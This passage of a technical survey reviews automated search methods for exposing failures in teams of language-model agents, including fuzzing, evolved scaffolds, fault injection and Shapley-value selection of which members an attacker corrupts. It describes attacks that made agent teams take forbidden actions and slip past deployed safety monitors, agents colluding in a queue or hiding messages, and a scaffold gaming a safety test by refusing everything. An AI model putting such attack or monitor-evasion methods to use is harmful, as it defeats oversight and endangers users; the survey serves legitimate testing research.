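A QD search treats two solutions as different only if their descriptors differ, and a person usually chooses the descriptors. A poor choice can make a failure impossible to find. Suppose the tester in the compute example uses the number of agents that give up after a refusal as the descriptor, instead of the number that retry at once. Cells 0 to 3 again start filled, with mixes that contain at most three agents that retry at once. The search can only fill a new cell by turning one more agent into the type that gives up, which never adds an agent that retries. All the scores are zero, so no new mix replaces a stored one. Every proposal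 therefore contains at most four agents that retry at once, and the search will not find the collapse however long it runs (own reasoning).

Descriptors can also merge failures that a tester would want to keep apart. If an offside pass and an own goal start with the ball in the same cell, MADRID keeps only the one with the higher regret for each reference. A single failure can also fill many cells. In the compute example, the nine cells from 12 to 20 all contain the same collapse, and the 8,160 cells of MADRID's archive led to a list of eleven weaknesses. The number of filled cells is therefore a poor count of distinct faults.

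Adding descriptors soon becomes impractical, because the number of cells multiplies with each one. If the tester used the counts of all eight types, the archive would need one cell for each of the 888,030 mixes, and filling it would mean testing every mix. Nikolaidis discusses two ways around this. One fixes the number of cells and spreads them evenly, but the cells become so large that most new solutions land in the same one. The other drops the grid and estimates how densely the search has covered each region. It has worked well in many dimensions when variety is the only goal, but extending it to searches that also use a score is future work.

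Testers can at least compare descriptors before they rely on them. Qian and colleagues generated about 4,370 maps without reference to any planner and then ran PBS on them. The number of obstacles predicted PBS's computing time better than a standard measure of congestion. They also tried using the regularity of a map's patterns as a descriptor, but many of the resulting maps were simple, with one large open space and obstacles along the edge. They suggest learning descriptors from human judgements of which maps differ.

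Failures of language-model agents rarely have an obvious numerical descriptor, so testers use categories instead. *T-MAP* (2026) tests single tool-using agents with an archive of eight risk categories by eight request styles, and a second language model scores each run on the agent's actions rather than its text.

### Lucky scores

Step 5 of MAP-Elites treats each score as exact, but with random simulators or language-model agents the score is an estimate from a few runs. Each cell keeps its highest estimate, so the archive collects lucky results. Suppose that each mix in some cell makes the group collapse in 20% of runs, and the tester scores each mix with four runs. The chance that a given mix collapses the group all four times is 0.16%, but among 1,000 such mixes there is an 80% chance that at least one does (own arithmetic). The archive then lists a failure rate of 100% for a mix whose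 real rate is 20%.

The lucky mix also keeps mixes that fail more reliably out of its cell. Even a mix that collapses every time can only equal its score, and in a tie the search keeps the mix already there. If the descriptor is a measurement such as the longest queue, chance can also put a solution in the wrong cell.

More repeats reduce the problem but leave fewer runs for new proposals. Nikolaidis observes that exact scores matter little at the start of a search, because better solutions will soon replace the early ones, so a tester can save most of the repeats for the end. A tester can also rerun the occupant each time a new solution challenges it, and compare averages over all runs so far. An occupant that scored well by luck then loses its place after a few challenges.

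However the search is run, the failures it reports need to be tested on new runs that played no part in selecting them. Qian and colleagues did this by testing each map on 200 further problems. If LaCAM3 solves 18% of the problems on a map, it will still fail five out of five about 37% of the time (own arithmetic), so five problems per map could not reliably distinguish such a map from one where it always fails. In this study the correction was small because the selected maps remained very hard.

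## What has automated search found in teams of language-model agents?

A tester can easily change many parts of a team of language-model agents, because the roles are paragraphs of text, the communication rules are a few lines of code, and each member's model is a single setting. The four searches below each change something different: the order in which members speak, the design of the whole team, which members an attacker controls, or the situation the members face. None of them has a probability model of the situations the team will face or a reference team from which to calculate regret, so their results depend heavily on the judge.

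### Reading a specification out of the code

Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, adapted *fuzzing*, a software-testing method that runs a program on many altered inputs and builds on the alterations that reach new parts of it. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes. Teams of agents mostly fail without crashing, so a tester needs a description of what the team should do, and developers rarely write one. FLARE drafts the description with language models and then tests the team against it:

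1. A *specification agent* reads the prompts, agent descriptions and settings in the source code, along with the rules of the software framework underneath. It writes down which agents depend on which, how the conversation should end, what each agent should produce and how it should use its tools.
2. A *space agent* lists the behaviours that the tests should reach. For each agent, these are its separate tasks plus three ways of going wrong: producing nothing for three turns, carrying on after the work is finished, and drifting away from the assignment. For the team, they are the legal orders in which agents can act.
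3. The fuzzer starts from task descriptions written by a language model. It changes one agent's model or its temperature, the setting that controls how random the wording is. If the team has no fixed speaking order, the fuzzer can also reorder the agents at the start. When a run reaches a new behaviour, the fuzzer becomes more likely to reuse that starting case and that kind of change.
4. A *failure agent* compares the log with the specification, and a *judge agent* reviews what it reports. They exchange messages until they agree or run out of rounds.

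The user's request stays fixed during step 3, because a different request would have a different correct answer and the specification might no longer apply. The wording of the prompts and the number of agents stay fixed too.

Hui and colleagues illustrate the method with ShortsMaker, a team that makes short videos. A script writer passes its text to a voice actor and a graphic designer, and a director combines the results, generates the video and then has to end the workflow. The developer had chosen a communication mode in which no agent may speak twice in a row, so the director could not send the closing message after generating the video, and the team was stuck in a loop. This is a clear collective failure, since the director's instructions and the speaking rule are each reasonable alone. It also seems to need no unusual input. Exposing it depended more on a judge with the information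 that the workflow was supposed to end than on a clever search.

### Sixty-one reported failures

Hui and colleagues ran FLARE on 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code, all built with the AutoGen framework. On average, the runs covered 96.9% of the legal orders between agents, compared with 87.4% for the best of three general-purpose fuzzers. FLARE reported 61 failures.

| What went wrong | Failures |
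|---|---|
| An agent did its own task wrongly | 25 |
| An agent misused a tool, skipped it or could not recover when it broke | 16 |
| The team did not stop, or stopped too early | 11 |
| Agents acted in the wrong order | 4 |
| The program crashed | 5 |

The paper describes the 56 failures other than crashes as previously unknown and unique to multi-agent systems. But 41 of them, in the first two rows, concern one agent's work. In one case, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome analysed Milan instead. Testing that agent alone might well have revealed this failure. The other 15, which are failures of stopping and ordering, fit the definition of a collective failure better (own count).

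The baselines found between two and six failures each, all crashes, because they had no judge that could detect anything else. The comparison therefore doesn't show that FLARE's search reached more failures than theirs, and one baseline found one more crash than FLARE did. A fairer test would apply FLARE's judges to the logs of all four methods. About two-thirds of the gap in coverage between 96.9% and 87.4% comes from a single chess program (own arithmetic), where FLARE covered the legal order and the baselines did not.

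### Can the two judging agents be trusted?

Human reviewers checked the specifications and found 61 of the 64 parts correct. They did not check the 61 failure reports, so the share of false alarms among those reports is unknown. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as the model behind FLARE, the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. Hui and colleagues credit the newer model's better reasoning, but more false alarms or ordinary variation between runs could also explain the rise.

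A second judging agent helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. FLARE's two judging agents see the same log and specification and follow the same chain of reasoning. The log also contains only the beginning, middle and end of each agent's messages, so neither judge can notice an error in the parts left out.

Other work shows that judges err in both directions. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that scored only the outcome of a run caught 34% of cases where an agent used the wrong tool, while judges that examined each step caught all of them. This supports FLARE's practice of checking the log. *Catching One in Five* (2026) also finds that language-model judges miss many defects in agents that carry out transactions over many turns in real use.

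False alarms can be specific to teams. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that blamed agents for errors they were only reporting. Three newer judges, instructed to distinguish making an error from reporting one, agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). According to the paper, this agreement shows that the judges are consistent, but showing that they are right still requires a comparison with human labels. The consensus between FLARE's two agents needs the same check. A search that relied on the original judge would tend to select teams whose members correct one another, rather than the failing teams a tester wants to find.

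When failures are rare, a large share of even a good judge's reports can be false. If 5% of runs fail and the judge flags all of them, along with 5% of the other runs, almost half of the flagged runs are false positives (own arithmetic).

### What 96.9% coverage leaves out

FLARE reports coverage as a fraction of a list of behaviours written by a language model. The human reviewers checked the specifications but not this list. If a team has a fixed speaking order, the list contains exactly one legal order, so a single normal run can bring coverage to 100%. This happened with the video-making team. FLARE marked its only legal order as covered, although the team could not stop.

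The denominator also covers only the order in which agents act, not what they say. The hypothetical stock and cash agents from earlier could take turns in an allowed order while they split purchases and delayed payments. Finding an order outside the list does not raise the fuzzer's score, so the search is not directed toward orders that nobody foresaw.

A tester can instead measure whether the tests would detect a fault. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) makes small changes to a team's specification, such as altering who may delegate to whom or which tools an agent may use, and checks whether the tests detect them. It created 1,084 altered versions of ten workflows. The paper's premise is that coverage shows only that a test ran some code, and a test can run faulty code without detecting the fault.

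### Evolving the team itself

FLARE never adds an agent or redesigns a team. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, let the search rewrite everything. Each candidate is a *scaffold*, a program that passes messages between several calls to a language model and combines the answers. The search starts from seven scaffolds that people designed, including one where copies of a model debate, and repeats these steps:

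1. Score each new scaffold on a capability test and a safety test.
2. Convert its name and code into a list of 12 numbers with a text-embedding model, which gives similar numbers to similar texts. Group all the scaffolds so far into clusters by these numbers.
3. In each cluster, keep the *Pareto front*. A scaffold is on the front if no other scaffold in the cluster is better on one score and at least as good on the other.
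4. Pick one or two scaffolds from the fronts, and have a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) modify the one or combine the two. Ten new scaffolds make up each generation.

The seven starting scaffolds, or *seeds*, illustrate the front. One scored 71.4 on a reading test and 40.8 on safety, and another scored 78.0 and 25.8. Each of the other five scored lower than one of these two on both measures, so if all seven were in the same cluster, only these two would survive.

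The clusters serve the same purpose as the cells in MAP-Elites, but their number and shape can change as the population grows. They depend on the text of a scaffold's code, so two teams with similar programs share a cluster even if they fail in different ways.

In its defensive mode, AgentBreeder looks for scaffolds that are both capable and safe. The safety score is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a language-model judge considers safe. Rosser and Foerster report an average improvement in this score of 79.4% across three runs, each with a different capability test. The improvement is relative to the safest seed, which scored 40.8 (own arithmetic). The table shows how the best scaffold from each run performed on new questions.

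| Capability test | Safety | Improvement in safety | Capability | Best seed's capability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 86.0 | 111% | 62.0 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| General knowledge | 84.4 | 107% | 84.0 | 81.6 | 76.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 49.2 | 21% | 36.8 | 32.4 | 86.8 |

The seeds scored between 85 and 87 on helpfulness. The only scaffold that kept both its capability and its helpfulness had the smallest gain in safety. Of the two with large gains, one lost 16 points in reading and the other lost about 10 points in helpfulness, so the average of 79.4% describes none of the three runs well.

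One scaffold from the science run reached a safety score of 95.2, but its helpfulness was only 49.6. It had exploited the safety test by declining to answer. Rosser and Foerster excluded it when choosing the best scaffolds, and they recommend a separate helpfulness test as one way to detect this kind of exploit.

The adversarial mode rewards both capability and unsafe responses, to imitate a designer whose goals accidentally reward harm. The model that writes the scaffolds is not told to make them unsafe. After ten generations, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe responses 81.6% of the time (± 4.8), compared with 76.8% (± 4.8) for the most harmful seed, so the intervals overlap. In the defensive experiment, one seed gave safe responses only 18% of the time, making it about as harmful as the worst scaffold from the adversarial search. The same seed gave unsafe responses only 46.4% of the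 time in the adversarial experiment, so its results differed between the two experiments by much more than the search's improvement over the most harmful seed.

Rosser and Foerster conclude that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's safety than to strengthen it. Their evidence is mixed, because the most capable scaffold from the adversarial search was unsafe only 26% of the time, less often than any seed. The arrangement of a team does matter, since the seeds' safety scores ranged from 18 to 41. But the tests score only the final answer, so they can't be used to identify which member let a harmful request through.

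### Which members matter most?

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *MASTRIKE* for an attacker who controls a few members of a team. Their teams have an orchestrator at the top, coordinators below it and specialists at the bottom, and several agents must approve any sensitive action. An attacker who can corrupt two members wants the pair that together defeats the most checks, and a defender wants to identify that pair to protect it.

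The search uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among its contributors. Let v(S) be the share of attempts in which the team carries out a forbidden action when the members in the set S are corrupted. In a hypothetical team of three agents, A, B and C, the tester measures v(S) for all eight possible sets.

| Corrupted members | None | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
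|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose the members are corrupted one after another. The amount each adds to the total depends on which members were corrupted before it. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
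| B, A, C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

For a team of n agents, the same average is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not include agent i, and the weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

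Corrupting C alone achieves nothing, so testing one member at a time would make C look harmless and lead to picking A and B. Corrupting A and B together reaches only 0.3, because B adds nothing to A. C is as important as A, and corrupting both reaches 0.9.

Two agents with high Shapley values may not make a strong pair, so Xu and colleagues also calculate an *interaction index*. For A and C, it is the average of v(S ∪ {A, C}) − v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {C}) + v(S) over the sets S that contain neither. S can be empty, which gives 0.6, or contain only B, which gives 0.3, so the index is 0.45. For A and B it is −0.45, and for B and C it is 0.15. The search adds each pair's index to its two Shapley values and picks the pair with the highest total. That pair is A and C, with 1.15, compared with 0.70 for B and C and 0.10 for A and B.

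A team of n agents has 2ⁿ subsets to measure. Xu and colleagues measured all 64 for a finance team with six agents that an attacker could corrupt, and a sample of 64 for their larger engineering and customer-relations teams. For a new task, they average the values from earlier tasks, giving more weight to similar tasks. A second language model then writes the manipulations for the chosen agents and revises them after each failure.

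With two corrupted members, this search made the team carry out the forbidden action in more than half of the malicious tasks on each of three frontier models from 2026. Four earlier methods, which chose members by their role descriptions or by similar rules of thumb, succeeded in fewer than a fifth. The manipulations were optimised against only one of the three models, so the weakness carried over between developers. Only a few members mattered in any task, and these varied from task to task. With the earlier methods, corrupting more members sometimes made the attack less successful, because the corrupted members contradicted one another and the rest of the team noticed.

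Success is easier to judge here than in FLARE, because it requires the team to call one particular tool. A low attack success rate can still mislead, because a team that cannot do a task will seldom do a malicious version of it. In some customer-relations tasks, the teams rarely completed even legitimate requests. The attacker in this study also knew every role and could read the messages between agents, so the rates apply to a well-informed attacker.

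Xu and colleagues gave some of the logs to safety monitors in use at the software company Salesforce. Some monitors were twice as accurate with some combinations of corrupted agents as with others. They often missed attacks in which each step looked plausible, as in the retail example.

### Inventing situations for agents to share

MASTRIKE uses a fixed list of tasks, whereas *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) generates new situations. Its simulated society has 100 agents of eight types, such as finance and health agents, with 32 tools between them. In each round, the program draws one or more agents at random, and a language model writes a scenario for them to complete with their tools, by cooperating or competing. Another model, the orchestrator, chooses which agent acts next and assigns the agents beliefs and emotions. Several judges rate each agent's conduct from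 −2 (catastrophic harm) to 2 (very helpful), and the worst rating counts. A further model summarises each agent's weaknesses for the model that writes the scenarios.

The writer received either no record of earlier scenarios, a list of them with their scores, or separate lists of its successes and failures. Each experiment ran for 100 rounds. For two of the four models tested, the table gives the percentage of scenarios in which at least one agent behaved unsafely.

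| Model under test | Scenario writer | No record | One list | Two lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nova Lite | 70 | 82 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | 47 | 27 | 66 |
| Nova Pro | Nova Lite | 29 | 33 | 24 |
| Nova Pro | DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 59 | 70 |

The record usually helped, although with 100 scenarios per cell, differences of less than about ten points could be chance. With Nova Lite as the writer, however, the scenarios became noticeably more alike when the writer saw its earlier ones, which quality-diversity search is meant to prevent. DeepSeek R1's scenarios stayed varied.

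The paper's main claim about groups is that, in every set-up, scenarios with several agents exposed unsafe behaviour more often than scenarios with one. Part of the difference must arise because a scenario counts as a failure if any of its agents is unsafe. If each agent behaved unsafely 20% of the time regardless of the others, a scenario with one agent would fail 20% of the time and one with three agents 49% (own arithmetic). A sample that a researcher checked by hand had about three agents per scenario. To show that interaction matters, the experiment would have to compare the same agent's behaviour alone and with other agents.

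That researcher agreed with 90.7% of the judges' decisions on 156 agents in 50 scenarios. This is better support than FLARE has for its failure reports, but it rests on the judgment of one member of the research team. Counting the worst rating also produces more false alarms. If three judges each wrongly and independently flagged 5% of safe agents, 14% of safe agents would receive a bad score (own arithmetic).

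The program draws the agents at random, so this search can tailor a scenario to a group but cannot look for the worst group. Other studies do vary the make-up of a population and its rewards.

### When testers list the faults first

In *fault injection*, the tester first lists what might go wrong, then causes each fault deliberately and observes whether the system copes. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compiles 15 types of fault from earlier research on language-model agents. Its program injects them by editing prompts, rewriting an agent's output before the others see it, or sending messages to the wrong place. The *robustness score* is the share of normally solvable tasks that a team still solves with the fault present.

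Jia and colleagues tested three teams, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. The table compares two of the teams. MetaGPT writes software in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents checks the answers and sends them back for correction.

| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
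| Overlapping or conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions from the user | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An instruction to trust another agent without checking | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The checking loop appears to catch many faults that pass through a sequence of agents, although some of the gap may be because the two teams did different tasks. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the stronger model made the team less robust because it followed instructions more faithfully. With GPT-5, the checking agent obeyed the corrupted instruction and let errors pass, while with DeepSeek-V3 it often ignored the instruction and caught them.

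Listing the faults in advance shows everyone what the test covers and lets testers apply the same faults to different teams. Testers also know the cause of each failure because they planted it, whereas FLARE's failure reports give a symptom and someone still has to trace the cause. But a test limited to 15 known types of fault cannot discover other types. MAS-FIRE also plants its faults in teams that otherwise work, whereas the video-making team was faulty as its developer wrote it. The 15 types can be combined into 105 pairs (own arithmetic), but the results above cover one type at a time.

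MASTRIKE lies between the two approaches, because the tester chooses the kind of fault in advance (a corrupted member) and the search determines where to put it. A search could place any fault on the MAS-FIRE list in the same way. Planted faults could also be used to test a search's judges. If FLARE's two agents read logs from runs with known faults, the share of faults they caught would directly measure their recall, and their reports on runs without faults would show how often they raise false alarms.

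## Can a search vary who is in the population and what they are rewarded for?

Most searches over teams of language-model agents vary neither membership nor rewards. FLARE changes one member's model at a time and AgentBreeder rewrites the program that connects the members, but neither varies what each member is trying to achieve. The idea of searching for settings that make a simulated society misbehave is older than language models and comes from researchers who simulate economies, cities and animal groups.

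### Breaking a model on purpose

A modeller usually *calibrates* a simulation, which means adjusting its parameters until the output matches real data. A good match does not show whether the conclusions would survive slightly different values. Miller (1998), in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, proposed finding out by trying to break the model automatically:

1. Set a narrow range around each calibrated value.
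2. Let an evolutionary algorithm propose settings within these ranges, run the simulation with each one, and score the run by how far its result departs from the calibrated result.
3. Combine and randomly alter the settings with the highest scores, and repeat.

The algorithm changes many parameters at once, so it can find effects that appear only when several change together. Miller tried the method on World3, a well-known model of global dynamics, and found small nonlinear effects that strongly influence the model's behaviour.

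In the compute example, such a test would start from the mix the operator plans to deploy and allow only a few replacements. A group with ten agents that retry at once collapses after two replacements, while a group with three such agents collapses after nine. The test therefore measures how close a planned group is to failure.

Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015), in *Beyond Corroboration*, object that this method searches only a small region, needs a target to compare against, and narrows towards a single kind of breakdown. They want to know everything a model can produce, and they borrow the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that any number of white swans cannot prove that all swans are white. Their method, *pattern space exploration*, builds on novelty search:

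1. Choose two or three measurements that describe the outcome of a run, and divide their ranges into cells, as with the descriptors in quality-diversity search.
2. Run some random settings, and count how many have landed in each cell so far.
3. Pick two stored settings at random and keep the one whose cell has the lower count. Do this again to get a second parent.
4. Combine the parents, alter the result at random and run it. If the model is random, run it several times and take the median of each measurement.
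5. Update the counts. If several settings share a cell, keep one of them at random and discard the others.

The method doesn't score how bad an outcome is, so no entry can keep its cell through a lucky score. Its preference for rare outcomes also reduces the number of runs needed. In the compute example, MAP-Elites needed about 860 runs to reach a collapse because it rarely chose the most advanced of its filled cells. Picking two cells and keeping the rarer one would at best double the chance of choosing that cell, which would cut the number of runs to about 430 (own arithmetic, ignoring the combination of parents).

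Chérel and colleagues first tested the method on a model of collective motion, in which individuals following simple rules form groups such as flocks. It found all the known kinds of collective motion and did much better than three sampling plans that fix every setting in advance. They then applied it to a model of how cities grew in the Russian Empire and the Soviet Union. Highly unrealistic outcomes there count as evidence against the model's assumptions.

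For someone testing AI agents, an unrealistic outcome is harder to interpret because it may be a real collective failure or a fault in the simulator, and the search cannot distinguish the two.

### Partners fixed in advance

Benchmarks for groups of learning agents, by contrast, usually fix the partners beforehand. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents a suite of test scenarios for 2 to 16 players. Each scenario combines a *substrate* (the map, the objects and the rules) with a *background population* of agents that the agents under test have never met. Developers may train their agents in the substrate but not in the scenario. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the usual arrangement as a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar individuals.

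A fixed suite lets developers compare training methods on the same partners. But MAESTRO showed that the worst co-player can depend on the environment, and a fixed suite covers only the co-player and environment pairs its designers included.

Research on language-model agents has also mostly varied groups by hand. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 scenarios, each built around one failure named in advance. Five are about agents that exploit incentives, for example by keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. Two are about groups that follow the majority or a leader instead of the evidence, and five are about teams that fail to adapt, clarify or settle a dispute. The other three cover overuse of a shared resource, hidden messages, and meaning that shifts as agents pass a text along.

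In each scenario, the researchers changed only how the agents interacted, such as who could talk to whom, whether one agent appeared to have authority, the group's composition or the size of an incentive. They kept the roles, prompts and objectives the same and repeated every condition. The environment was deterministic, and the measure of failure was defined in advance and applied from outside the group.

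In one scenario, which resembles the compute example, several agents compete for a limited supply of cheap GPU time, and an agent can pay a fee to guarantee its place in the queue. Huang and colleagues varied the fee. Two agents could repeatedly move each other forward and delay the rest, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Warnings in the instructions often did not stop such behaviour when it was profitable and the environment did not prevent it.

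In group discussions, the majority view won even when the moderator initially opposed it, so a safeguard that works at the start of a run may fail after several rounds. Teams performed worst when their assignments were moderately ambiguous. Agents followed clear instructions and organised themselves when instructions were very vague, but partial instructions clashed with their own attempts to adapt. A tester who tried only the clearest and vaguest assignments would have missed the worst case.

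These scenarios measure how often known failures occur under chosen conditions. Huang and colleagues report frequent failures, but each scenario includes an opportunity for its failure, such as the queue guarantee, so the frequencies do not describe ordinary deployments.

### Mixing selfish and cooperative agents

The worst mix can also lie between the extremes. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied three games in which individual and group interests conflict. In one, the *collective risk dilemma*, each of n players either contributes to preventing a disaster or keeps one point. If at least half contribute, everyone receives two points. The table gives the group's total for one round, calculated here from the paper's rules.

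| Number who contribute | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 64 |
| One fewer than half | 3 | 33 |
| Exactly half | 10 | 160 |
| Everyone | 8 | 128 |

The worst group has almost enough contributors to prevent the disaster, because they give up their points and it happens anyway. A tester who tried only all contributors or none would see totals of 128 and 64 for the larger group, and would miss both the worst total and the best.

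Willis and colleagues varied the mix of selfish and collective strategies across its range. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words, either for a selfish player or for one that values the group, and then to turn it into a program. They collected 512 programs per model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. They then drew groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from one model's programs, with different proportions of selfish to collective, and played each combination 200 times. The models differed substantially in how well their groups did.

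A second experiment let the mix change by itself. It simulated 512 users who each started with one model and one attitude. After every round of games, a user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and could copy the peer's choice, with a probability that rose with the difference. In larger groups, the population settled into mostly selfish mixes with poor results for everyone.

The rules of the *public goods game*, another of the games, suggest one reason. The game doubles each contribution of one point and shares it equally among all n players, so a contributor gets back only 2/n of a point. A player who keeps the point therefore gains 1 − 2/n, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64 (own arithmetic). The group still does best if everyone contributes, but each player's incentive to keep the point is nearly twice as strong in the larger group.

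The programs cannot exchange messages, and each sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round. The results therefore apply best to assistants that share a service without knowing about one another. Willis and colleagues give the example of a rate-limited service, and also mention a real case in which AI companies' web crawlers competed to download training data and overloaded some small code-hosting sites.

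### Five extremists among 104 agents

A few unusual members may be enough to change a group's outcome. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated 104 agents who discuss a congressional election and rate their views on scales from 1 to 7. Five of them, placed at random, were told to hold an extreme view and never change it. The study measured *drift*, which is how far the population's average rating moved towards the extreme by the end of the discussion.

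The drift depended heavily on the model behind the agents. It was between 2.8 and 2.9 points for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but only 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average includes the extremists, but five agents out of 104 can add at most 0.29 points by themselves (own arithmetic), so most of the drift came from the others. Claude's agents did not refuse to take part or add disclaimers, so neither explains its smaller drift.

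However, Chen and colleagues measured this drift from the ratings before the discussion, not from a run without extremists. The figures overstate the extremists' effect if the other agents would have moved in the same direction just by talking to one another, and understate it if they would have moved the opposite way. A search over membership should therefore run each proposed mix with and without the suspected members, so that it doesn't attribute to them changes that would have happened anyway.

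The researchers also varied the share of extremists, from none to about 10%, and their placement in the network. But they varied each factor in a different scenario: the model in the election, the share in a financial crisis and the placement in an epidemic. This design cannot find a harmful combination of the three.

### When the reward changes the population

Rewards are harder to search over than a population's membership because they can change that membership. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of twenty agents that solve the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents lost 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other they paid one unit for each token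 of output.

When an agent ran out of money and went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a replacement. A third condition removed two agents at random in each round and copied a random member, to show the effect of rewriting without selection. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

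| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Charging for tokens made the agents terse, as intended, but also made most of their answers wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, those that used more tokens were more accurate (a correlation of 0.82), because working through a calculation takes text. Selecting for short answers therefore selected for wrong ones, even though the market did not penalize mistakes. An agent that used about 310 tokens lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round (own arithmetic).

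Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the control, where removal was random, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but the rewriting may itself favour more elaborate answers. Charging for tokens left accuracy 27 points below its starting level and 57 points below the control (own arithmetic).

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because the link between tokens and accuracy is well known. They expect such links to be harder to foresee in general, which causes several problems for a search over rewards:

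- The judge has to measure things that the reward doesn't mention. A judge that looked only at cost would have rated the token market a success.
- The judge cannot rely on signs of intent. These agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so their logs contain no plan to cut corners.
- The mix that a tester proposes is only the starting mix. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. A search that stores a mix together with a reward scheme has to record what the population became as well as how it began.

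A reward can also change agents' behavior without many rounds of selection, because agents respond to what their instructions promise them. The affected behavior may be something the reward doesn't mention. In one scenario that Huang and colleagues studied, a shared reward combined with a penalty for idleness led agents to abandon their assigned roles.

### Generating the members

A search over agent mixes also needs a supply of different agents, but a language model asked for diverse characters, or *personas*, tends to produce agreeable, stereotypical ones. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by evolving the program that writes the personas rather than the personas themselves.

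The program receives a short description of a setting, such as customers of food-delivery apps in London, and a few traits that matter there, such as budget. It first decides where each of 25 personas falls on these traits, then writes a full description of each persona. A language model answers a questionnaire as each persona, and the answers place the persona at a point with one coordinate per trait. The program is scored on six measures of how well the 25 points spread out. Another language model then rewrites the program's code, keeping its two stages, and the search continues from the versions that do best on each measure. The search ran for 500 iterations.

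One of the six measures is *coverage*, the share of the space of possible answers that the personas reach, estimated from random samples. The table compares the best evolved program with three alternatives.

| Source of the personas | Coverage, questionnaires used in the search | Coverage, new questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote for diversity, without a search | 0.68 | 0.65 |
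| Data set based on US population statistics | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Standard generator from the Concordia simulation library | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The evolved program did best in both columns. Its lead over the best alternative was moderate, at 0.04 on the questionnaires used in the search and 0.09 on the new ones. A tester needs to run the search only once, because the program can then produce new populations with little compute.

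Paglieri and colleagues designed the method for stress tests, where a rare and extreme user may cause a failure that an average one will not, so it ignores how common each persona is. They point out that a tester can reweight the personas afterwards to match a real population, which would help estimate how often a failure occurs in deployment.

However, personas that cover a wide range of traits may not cover a wide range of group behaviours. Each persona answers alone, and the simulation erases the persona's memory after every question. Two personas with very different answers might behave alike in a shared queue, and a dangerous mix might consist of ordinary personas in unusual proportions. The score also rewards variety regardless of harm. The method could supply the agent types for a search over mixes, but that search would still be needed.

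### A joint search and its cost

No published quality-diversity search appears to vary both the mix of language-model agents in a population and their rewards, although such work may exist under another name. The closest work searches over communication instead. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs that decide which agents share which discoveries, and when, in a game about combining elements to make new ones. With the best program, the group made 37% more discoveries than with the best standard method. The search tried 200 programs and averaged each score over 30 simulations, using ten simple simulated agents rather than language models.

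That search kept the agents and their goal the same and tried to improve the group. Reversing the sign of the score would make it look for communication rules that harm the group. Adding the mix and the rewards to what it varies would take more work, as a design for the compute example shows:

1. A proposal is a mix of twenty agents and one of the five reward schemes. Each agent's instructions state the scheme, which might be payment per finished job, payment per correct job or an equal share of the group's output.
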